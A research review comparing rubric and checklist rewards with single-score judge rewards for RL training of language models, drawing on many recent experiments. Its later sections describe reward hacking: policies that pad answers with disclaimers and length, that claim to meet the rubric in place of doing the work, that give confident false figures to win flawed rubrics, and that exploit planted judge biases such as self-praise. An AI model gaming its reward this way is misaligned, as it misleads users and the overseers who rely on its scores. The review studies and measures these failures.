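However, the claim in the paper's title is too broad. The policy trained on Skywork's pairs beat the checklist-trained policy on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The checklist-trained policy did better at following explicit requirements, but the tests that measure this resemble checklists themselves. When Liu and colleagues retested the checklist-trained policy on InFoBench, it scored 81.5 instead of 84.1, so small gaps between rows from different papers mean little.

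Accuracy on test pairs poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, Skywork was 89.9% accurate and the checklist 80.7%, but training with the checklist produced a policy that followed instructions better.

### Splitting, information or computation

Using criteria splits the overall score into parts, but it can also give the judge information it didn't have, and checking the criteria adds computation. In experiments that separate these effects, most of the gain came from what the criteria contain, and a smaller, less reliable part came from splitting the score.

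*C2* has the best controls. Its rubric-free judge was trained on the same 5,000 preference pairs as the full method, and all the rubrics came from the base model, so neither method had outside information. When the rubric-free judge wrote and applied its own rubrics, its average accuracy changed from 55.0% to 52.8% with Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 75.6% with Qwen3. Splitting the judgment into criteria without adding information therefore had little effect. The full method reached 58.3% with Tulu3 and 78.5% with Qwen3.

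Because *C2* used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the rubric-free judge, Kawabata and Sugawara also gave that judge 2.5 times as many votes and took the majority. *C2* stayed about two to three points ahead on RewardBench. The amount of training data was not matched, however. *C2* had nearly three times as many training examples, built from the same pairs. Much of the gain also depended on learning from misleading rubrics. Without them, *C2*'s average over three tests was 60.9% for Tulu3, slightly below the rubric-free judge's 61.4%, and 80.7% for Qwen3, above the judge's 79.6%. Training policies with DPO on pairs from *C2* instead of the rubric-free judge raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 19.0% to 25.0% for Tulu3 and from 38.2% to 40.9% for Qwen3.

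The checklist experiment offers more support for splitting the judgment into separate items. When the 72B model wrote the lists from the instructions alone, the policy scored 84.3 on InFoBench, compared with 76.1 when trained with the overall judge. Also using failed answers to write the lists made no difference on InFoBench but raised IFEval from 76.9 to 78.6. The checklist method used more computation, because its judge produced 25 scores per item instead of 25 for the whole answer. With five scores per item, which matches the overall judge's total for a five-item list, the policy did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but its gains on FollowBench, a third test of instruction-following, were less consistent. Viswanathan and colleagues had their judge score each item separately, whereas the judge in *C2* read the whole rubric and made one choice, which may explain part of the difference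 between the two results.

The other training experiments leave open at least one explanation for their gains besides the use of criteria. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept the computation used for judging about equal but added information, namely written reasons and attribute ratings. The main comparisons of Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM include no rubric-free judge trained on the same pairs. More computation alone doesn't explain their lead over RM-R1 and RRM, two 7-billion-parameter reasoning judges that took 170 to 260 seconds per 100 prompts, compared with about 131 for Rubric-RM and 34 for Rubric-ARM. It could explain part of their lead over a third judge, JudgeLRM, which took only 26 seconds. Extra computation does help both rubric judges, since majority votes over five runs added 2.9 points for Rubric-RM and 1.4 for Rubric-ARM.

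Tests that use the same judge and change only who writes the rubric show how much the rubric's content matters. In *C2*, the Tulu3 judge rose from 55.0% to 70.4% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B. But Qwen3-32B, the larger model, saw both answers, so its criteria could pass on its opinion of which was better. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted people's choices between images with 75.9% accuracy without a rubric and 79.2% with its own. Rubrics from a much smaller model gave 77.5%, just under half of that gain. A small model probably knows little that Gemini doesn't, so this suggests that splitting the judgement into criteria helps in itself, though the rubric may also have made the judge spend longer on each pair. But in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), asking judges to reason step by step didn't consistently help, while rubrics raised a 30-billion-parameter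 judge's average from 71.7 to 74.8.

*RubricBench* (2026) tested the same judges with their own rubrics and with rubrics written by people, keeping the other settings unchanged. The judges did worse with their own, and extra computation during judging didn't close the gap.

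## Training comparisons between checklist rewards and single-score rewards

Preference pairs usually stay fixed during training, but in reinforcement learning the judge must keep scoring new answers as the policy changes. A fair comparison of checklist and single-score rewards trains the same policy on the same prompts with the same judge and changes only the reward. Gunjal and colleagues compared five rewards this way in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which several later experiments use as a baseline.

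### Five rewards for one policy

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model without instruction tuning, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o (medicine) or o3-mini (science) generated a list of criteria from a reference answer, 7.5 criteria on average. Qwen2.5-7B then generated sixteen answers per prompt, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the Qwen model for 300 steps.

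| Reward | What the judge reads besides prompt and answer | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score | Nothing | A mark from 1 to 10 |
| Reference score | A reference answer | A mark from 1 to 10 |
| Generic criteria | Four criteria, the same for every prompt | Yes/no verdicts, equally weighted |
| Prompt-specific criteria, summed | The prompt's own criteria | Yes/no verdicts, weighted by importance |
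| Prompt-specific criteria, read together | The prompt's own criteria | A mark from 1 to 10 |

The medical policies were tested on HealthBench, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Reading the criteria together gave the best results overall. It beat the direct score by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, and the reference score by a small margin on both. Summing the verdicts worked somewhat less well, and the generic criteria did worse than either prompt-specific design.

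Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AMARIS* that their method scores 31.2% on HealthBench and 37.6% on GPQA-Diamond. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 22.7% and 35.0%. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, is a modest 2.6 percentage points, or about 7% in relative terms.

The reward that performed best gave the judge a written list of criteria but did not ask for yes/no verdicts. The reward that added up yes/no verdicts came second, even though it used seven or eight judgements per answer instead of one. Gunjal and colleagues attribute its lower performance to the hand-set weights, which they call brittle. The study is therefore stronger evidence for telling the judge what to look for than for adding up yes/no verdicts.

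### Why the generic criteria did badly

The four generic criteria are that an answer be correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. Gunjal and colleagues argue that such a list misses what a particular prompt requires and the mistakes that are common in answers to it. But their generic list was also at a disadvantage because the prompt-specific criteria gave GPT-4o-mini facts from the reference answers, while with the generic ones it had to decide unaided whether a medical claim was true. In addition, four equally weighted yes/no verdicts allow only five different rewards, so there must be many ties among sixteen answers.

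Later results suggest that generic criteria can work when a developer removes these disadvantages. Wu and colleagues had a model write one list of criteria for a whole field, based on the policy's own answers, and revise it during training. Policies trained on this shared list scored 35.6% on HealthBench and 41.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.0% and 41.6% for policies trained with a separate evolving list for each prompt. The shared list did slightly better on one of the two writing tests.

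Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, kept the criteria generic but had a judge compare two answers on each criterion and pick the better one. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Whether an answer is concise, for example, is hard to judge with a yes or no, but much easier to judge against a second answer. On HealthBench, this method outperformed all the baselines they trained, including one with prompt-specific rubrics. It also introduced its criteria one at a time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the comparison format alone.

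### How much of the gain comes from the reference answer

In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues held out 1,000 HealthBench conversations and trained on about 3,500 others, for which physicians had written criteria. In all three setups that used criteria, the judge read the whole list at once and gave one overall score.

| Training | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, no reward | 20.4% |
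| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Reference score | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Criteria written from reference answers | 35.9% |

The best rubric design beats the direct score by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer without any criteria beats it by 7.8. Written criteria therefore add 4.2 points when both rewards use reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues also say that their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" the reference score, but the gap is 0.3 points. They report only one figure per condition, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reverse that result.

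Comparing the direct score with criteria written without reference answers is more interesting, since neither judge has seen a correct answer. A capable rubric writer could still pass on knowledge that the judge lacks. Gunjal and colleagues varied the model that wrote the criteria, and the policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, with the highest score coming from GPT-4o's criteria. When GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge, wrote the criteria, the policy scored 32.7%. That was 8.8 points above the policy trained on the direct score, although the criteria contained nothing from a stronger model. Even criteria from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a policy that scored 31.9%.

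This looks like a real benefit from writing the criteria down. It is much larger than the one in Kawabata and Sugawara's preference experiments, where a judge's own rubrics barely changed its accuracy. Some of the difference may be because their judge saw both answers at once and could notice how they differed, while GPT-4o-mini marked each answer alone and a list gave it the same standard for all sixteen. The benefit may instead reflect how HealthBench is scored. It awards points for meeting criteria, so a policy trained on any medical checklist may learn to meet more of them.

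### Small judges and large ones

Gunjal and colleagues also tested how well judges could tell better answers from worse ones. They took about 3,000 health prompts with clinician-approved answers and had o3 write a worse version of each answer, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judges of different sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10. Every judge scored the better answer higher more often when given the criteria, and the smallest judges improved most. Criteria written without reference answers helped less, but judges still did better with them than with no criteria.

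This test suits checklists unusually well because a list of required content makes a deleted warning easy to detect. If the reference answers were the approved answers, the criteria also described the text that the judge was supposed to prefer.

Better judging carried over to training only in part. The next table gives the scores of policies trained with four different judges.

| Judge during training | Criteria read together | Direct score |
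|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The criteria helped with every judge, although the difference was only 0.1 points with the 14-billion-parameter model. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics also make the result depend less on the choice of judge, because the scores span 2.9 points with criteria and 3.4 without. But this holds only when the smallest judge is included. Among the other three, the scores span 2.9 points with criteria and 0.5 without. With criteria, the smallest Qwen judge produced a better policy than the two larger Qwen judges. This odd ordering suggests that chance alone can change a training run's score by about a point.

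### Summed verdicts against an overall score from the same judge

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the checklist without reference answers. They trained a 12-billion-parameter image-generation model for virtual try-on, which combines a photo of a person with a picture of a garment to show the person wearing it. Cloth can hang in different ways, so many images are acceptable and there is no single reference image from which to derive criteria.

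GPT-5-mini supplied every reward. For the overall score, it rated each image from 0 to 1 using short descriptions of strong, mixed and poor results. For the checklist, it first wrote a weighted list of criteria for the prompt and then judged each one yes or no. For the third reward, which Ikezogwo and colleagues call implicit error counting, it internally counted the errors in each of five aspects, such as the garment's shape and the realism of the image, and returned only a graded score for each. The reward was the average of the five scores. After training, GPT-5 counted errors in the trained models' images, weighting serious ones more heavily.

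| Reward | Errors, garment photographed flat | Errors, garment worn by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.02 | 5.49 |
| Overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 |
| Summed checklist | 5.60 | 5.53 |
| Implicit error counting | 5.31 | 5.20 |

Training with the overall score gave better results than training with the checklist on both kinds of picture, and on the harder kind the checklist left the model slightly worse than before training. The judge took two steps to apply the checklist and only one to give an overall score, so less computation can't explain the checklist's worse results. Error counting did best, but it led the overall score by less than a tenth of an error, on a measure that itself counts errors.

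In both this experiment and the medical one, the best reward named what to look for and then let the judge return a graded score, so the results conflict less than they first appear to. The medical criteria written without references also helped, but the judge read those criteria together, whereas the try-on checklist added up separate verdicts. This difference in method is a plausible explanation for the differing results, but the subject matter also differs.

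Wu and colleagues compared rewards on text, using the same model for all the scoring. A policy trained on an overall score from a judge with reference answers scored 1.2 to 3.9 points lower than one trained on their evolving rubrics. A policy trained on a frozen version of the shared rubric scored 1.0 to 3.2 points lower than the evolving-rubric policy on seven benchmarks. An overall score from a judge with reference answers was therefore about as good a reward as a frozen rubric.

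### Adding an overall score to the criteria

Because the two designs have different blind spots, an obvious step is to use both. With s_r as the weighted share of criteria met and s_g as the overall score, both between 0 and 1, one hybrid reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + \alpha\, s_g}{1+\alpha}$$

In this design, α falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps. Early on, answers to the same prompt differ widely in general quality, and the overall score can distinguish them. Later the answers become more alike, and the criteria capture the remaining differences better.

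A controlled experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with different parts of this reward and kept the prompts, settings and training budget the same. GPT-5 wrote the criteria, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B marked each one yes, partly or no. Another version added programs that check requirements such as word counts. WritingBench scores each piece of writing against criteria for its prompt.

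| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Criteria only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Criteria and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Criteria, overall score and programs | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The criteria and the overall score tied on explicit instructions. The criteria led by 4.7 points on writing, but GPT-5, a stronger model than the judge, wrote the criteria, and the test's format favours them. Skywork, which also gives only a single score, did slightly better on writing than the criteria alone. Adding the overall score to the criteria gained 1.0 and 0.5 points, about as much as repeated evaluations vary. The programs made a clearer difference on IFEval, a test whose requirements programs can check.

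The hybrid seemed to help more when the same components ranked ready-made answers. On RewardBench 2, a newer edition of the standard test of answer pairs and groups, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 77.0 with criteria alone, 80.0 with an overall score alone and 84.7 with both. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older and weaker judge, scored 72.2, 66.3 and 76.5 respectively. Criteria alone therefore did better than the overall score for the weaker judge but slightly worse for the stronger one, which agrees with the finding that small judges benefit most from a list. If that pattern holds, there is less reason to replace an overall score with criteria as judges improve, but still reason to combine them.

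### How steady training is

"Stable" can describe a judge that repeats its scores, a training run that doesn't collapse, or several runs that reach the same result. The hybrid experiment measured the first directly by having the judge score the same sixteen answers ten times for each of 100 prompts with checkable requirements. With criteria and an overall score combined, 18.6% of advantages changed sign between scorings, so the same answer would have been reinforced in one pass and discouraged in another. With programs, the rate fell to 11.8%. Advantages can flip even when individual verdicts are highly repeatable, because one changed verdict can reorder answers that nearly tie.

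The try-on experiment showed no advantage for checklists within a training run. The rewards from the overall score and the checklist both fluctuated widely over 60 steps, and the checklist reward peaked and then collapsed. The reward from implicit error counting rose smoothly. When the judge had to list the errors explicitly and a formula converted the list into a reward, training regressed early on. Splitting the judgement into explicit parts added noise, because GPT-5-mini described nearly identical images in different words and found different numbers of errors in them. In one such pair, it found no errors in one image and seventeen in the other.

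*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports more favourable results for rubrics. Policies trained on a single verifiable reward improved early and then levelled off or declined on many benchmarks, while policies trained on rubric rewards usually held or extended their gains for longer. However, the single reward was an automatic correctness check, which gives much coarser feedback than a judge's overall score. The best results on different benchmarks also came from different points in training, so no single model had all the gains.

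Motwani and colleagues provide the best evidence on variation between runs, with five random seeds for each of two rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction and measured how often a judge preferred its stories to the untrained model's. One reward was a single score from a judge that had read the whole rubric, and the win rate levelled off early at between 55% and 65%. The other reward used their one-criterion-at-a-time comparisons, and the win rate reached about 75% by step 1,300. The gap is large relative to the variation between seeds.

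This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate criteria. The method that uses them also compares answers instead of marking them individually, and it adds a new criterion every 100 steps. It needs far more judgements too: comparing every pair in a group of sixteen answers takes 120 per criterion, while marking each answer once takes sixteen. The benchmark compares pairs of stories, as the method's reward does. On a second writing benchmark, which scores each story, the method led by only 80.9 to 80.3. Still, the judge in the runs that plateaued early had a full written rubric, so explicit criteria alone did not keep the policy improving.

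Training can also give consistently poor results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that three runs with summed criteria averaged 26.0 on a test using physicians' criteria, with a spread of only 2.2, while the untrained model scored 54.1. None of these experiments used several seeds for both a summed yes/no checklist and a plain overall score, so the claim that a checklist makes training steadier lacks a direct test.

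### Tests that resemble the reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini to grade answers both during training and in the final evaluation on HealthBench, which is itself a checklist. A policy that had learned to write answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly, or to satisfy checklists, would score well for that reason alone. The results from training on physicians' criteria partly test the second explanation. Those criteria were written for the same benchmark as the test criteria, so they should have given the best score if similarity to the test were decisive, but criteria that a model wrote from reference answers scored 1.1 points higher.

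GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because it is scored only on whether the chosen option is right. But the model writing the science criteria was instructed to include the correct final answer where a question required one. A judge using those criteria could therefore check a response against the correct answer, which a judge giving the direct score had to work out. The reference score is a fairer comparison, and the gain over it was small. Gunjal and colleagues averaged ten evaluations and report confidence intervals, but all ten used the same trained policy, so the intervals don't cover differences between training runs.

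*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared policies trained to retrieve documents for answering questions, changing only the reward. Two judges that never saw the training rubric, one of them from a different model family than the training judge, scored the final answers from 1 to 10 against a known correct answer. The policy trained with a rubric based on experts' judgements scored higher than the others, so it had improved at more than satisfying that rubric. The other policies were trained on sparse rewards, which gave a useful signal in only about 6.5% of GRPO groups, or on measures of retrieval alone. None of the policies was trained on a judge's overall score.

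## Measurements of reward hacking under checklist rewards

Reward models that give a single score are known to be exploitable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimised against a learned reward model and used a "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that pushing the learned score past a certain point lowers the gold score. Length is a common way to exploit such models, because they tend to score longer answers higher even when those answers are no better (Qin, Xie and colleagues, *ImpossibleRubrics*, 2026).

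Checklist rewards can produce the same rise and fall. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on summed yes/no criteria for longer than usual. When GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria from the prompt alone, the policy's benchmark scores and its win rate against a stronger model peaked early and then dropped quickly. Such a drop can come from the judge's errors or from faults in the checklist, and Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to tell the two apart.

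### Credits that stronger judges reject

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained four times, twice on about 12,500 medical prompts and twice on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own fixed criteria. In each field, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. A panel of three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers. Because the panel used the same criteria, any gap between its reward and the training reward comes from the judging.

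Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict. The figures are shares of all verdicts.

| Judge | Wrongly passed, medicine | Wrongly failed, medicine | Wrongly passed, science | Wrongly failed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
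| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The two weakest judges err mainly by being too lenient.

During training, the researchers tested the policy every 25 steps on 300 held-out prompts. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge passed this time but had failed at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three reference judges reject:

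$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit and 0 otherwise. If the training judge newly credits four equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects one of those credits, the rate is 25%. The measure is conservative because a credit that only two panel members reject doesn't count.

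| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

The starting exploitation rates are not in themselves signs of hacking. The untrained policy met about a quarter of the medical criteria, as judged by the panel. A rough calculation from GPT-4o-mini's error rates suggests that more than a third of the credits it gave that policy were wrong. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%, which is within the range of its exploitation rate throughout training. In science, the calculation gives 43% for GPT-4o-mini, well below the observed 63%, perhaps because newly passed criteria are often borderline cases.

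The upward trend is better evidence, but a criterion that loses credit and regains it counts as new each time, so the rate can rise partly because genuine gains are running out. The reward curves show that they did run out. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy kept most of its improvement, but its training reward continued to climb after progress had stopped. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards rose together. A difference in strictness alone wouldn't explain this contrast because, as Yang and colleagues note, a fixed bias in either judge can't make the curves diverge.

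Scores on physicians' criteria from HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. (The paper says that the first policy lost a quarter of its gain, but the loss is about a fifth by these scores.) When larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

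The panel is a less reliable standard for judging GPT-OSS-120B than for judging GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts less than the panel's members did, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them about as well as the members did. When GPT-OSS-120B disagrees with a single member, there is therefore little reason to trust one over the other.

### How judges come to pass unmet criteria

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 new credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the training judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted these explanations. The errors fell into three groups of similar size, which can be illustrated with invented criteria for the headache question.

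In 36% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. For example, it might pass "names the warning signs and says to call an ambulance if one appears" when the answer only names the signs. In 35%, the judge treated something implied as explicit. Advice to "relax at home with your family" might pass a criterion that requires telling the user not to stay alone overnight. In the remaining 29%, the judge matched the answer to the criterion too loosely, for instance by accepting "tell your doctor about any medication" as a warning about blood thinners.

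GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more and more near misses rather than finding a new exploit. The classification has no independent check, because GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose verdicts defined the errors.

Errors on compound criteria look the easiest to prevent, because each criterion can be limited to one requirement. Zhang and colleagues already tell GPT-4.1 to write rubrics this way. In their example, naming George Washington as the first US president and saying that he served two terms are separate criteria. Sending the judge one criterion per call seems to matter less. In a test on medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues found that it changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

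Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a far cruder trick in *OPD Before RL*. They first trained a policy to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it further on rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B. After 600 steps, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers to science questions for referring to the rubric or commenting on their own correctness, structure or length. The judge gave full marks to one answer that, in the published excerpt, describes a statistical physics derivation instead of giving it, says it is at least 7,000 words long, and declares that it meets the rubric.

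The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it not to give credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A different first stage largely prevented the problem. In that version, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's predictions for each next token. After the same rubric training, the search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers, and regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889.

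The boast in the physics answer earned credit on every criterion, so splitting the reward into a long list of small parts did not protect against it.

### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier judges on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge. They add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, once with the rubric in view and once without it:

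$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write the same response without seeing the rubric as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. But stopping at the right time made only a modest difference. Across three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training reward.

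In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science by the panel's verdicts when its instructions included the rubric. Without the rubric, the policies trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above about 0.38 and 0.36, respectively. Much of the task was therefore anticipating the rubric's criteria rather than learning to write answers that met them.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the list, because it takes answers written to satisfy the list as its standard.

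### Meeting the criteria with a worse answer

To examine the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, whose errors were relatively few and stable. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they rated the answers without it. These figures don't quite match the paper's own counts, which give 86.3% and 82.2% once ties are excluded. On 304 of the 432 prompts without a tie, the judges favoured the trained policy with the rubric and the original model without it.

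The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell more with the weaker training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the best of the four trained policies won only 37.6% of overall comparisons with its starting model.

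Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance in the criteria. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. Only one of the headache rubric's four criteria, "states nothing false", is absence-based. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

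During training, the share of presence-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so a policy can meet these criteria with a stock sentence. Average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, length correlated with the number of presence-based criteria met (0.53) but not with the number of absence-based criteria met.

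The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a higher error rate. The judges' scale counts errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more, so a long answer can score worse than a short one even if the same proportion of its claims is true. At an error rate of 10%, for example, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and one with 50 has five. The researchers' analysis of individual claims is consistent with this explanation. As answers met more presence-based criteria, they contained more false claims, so a patient would read more of them, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed.

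The judges' instructions also affect the result. Judges had to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes almost exactly the way the trained policy's answers had changed. Other instructions could have produced a smaller preference for the original model, but answers that had nearly tripled in length would probably still have scored poorly for conciseness.

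Ratings fell less on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24 points for overall quality and 1.38 for conciseness. A likely reason is that answers to these prompts grew only 1.7 times longer. Mahmoud and colleagues instead link the smaller drop to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which give 22.5% of the weight to checking that something is absent. But the policy had not trained on those criteria, and the judges in this comparison didn't see them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop.

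The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is correlational, because nobody in this study retrained the policy with more weight on absence-based criteria. Adding up the verdicts may also have contributed, since it lets an answer offset a false statement by mentioning more facts. Each setting had only one training run, and models made all the quality judgements.

A checklist can contain wrong criteria as well as too many of the same type. Qin and colleagues tested this with 150 questions that could not be answered from the supplied documents. Eleven models each wrote a rubric for every question, and Claude Opus 5 then wrote answers designed to score highly. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one that admitted the answer was missing from the documents. The share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% to 26%, depending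 on which model wrote them.

In one case, the question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for the figure 0.0%, wrongly treating the absence of trials as proof that the drug has no effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. A flawless judge would not have fixed this, because the error was in the criterion.

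No policy was trained on these rubrics, and the attacker could read them, which a policy in training usually can't. The measured exploitation rate also depends heavily on the version of the checker used to detect dishonesty. On 45 of the harder questions, three versions gave rates of 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6% for identical answers.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting, or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both visible by adding a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

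$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

J_clean is the score from 0 to 1 that a judge gives an answer against the rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has one chosen feature and 0 if not. The main experiments set α to 0.5, so the feature was worth as much as half of a perfect score. The researchers could then track the clean score separately while training the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the biased score.

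The researchers tested four features on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The features were a favoured word or phrase, a warm closing, self-praise, and a rigid layout. They defined hacking as beginning when the biased reward had diverged from the clean reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
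|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Favoured phrase | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Favoured word | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

No hacking appeared in the other two settings, a warm closing on VerInstruct and a rigid layout on HealthBench. The researchers suggest that the policy rarely produced these features by chance, so it had little opportunity to learn that they increased the reward.

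The odds ratio measures whether a feature accompanied good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. Wang and colleagues argue that a feature with a high ratio is easier to discover, because training reinforces it along with the good answers that contain it. Self-praise supports this, since it was more common in bad answers and started late.

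The finer ordering is less reliable. The researchers say the pattern holds for every bonus size they tested, but their figures don't support this. With α at 0.3 and at 1.0, the favoured phrase on HealthBench had a lower ratio than the rigid layout on VerInstruct, yet hacking began more than 180 steps earlier.

After the policy discovered a feature, the feature spread faster if the policy could write it easily. In every hacked run except the one with the rigid layout, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66% of attempts for the layout and 95% to 100% for the others.

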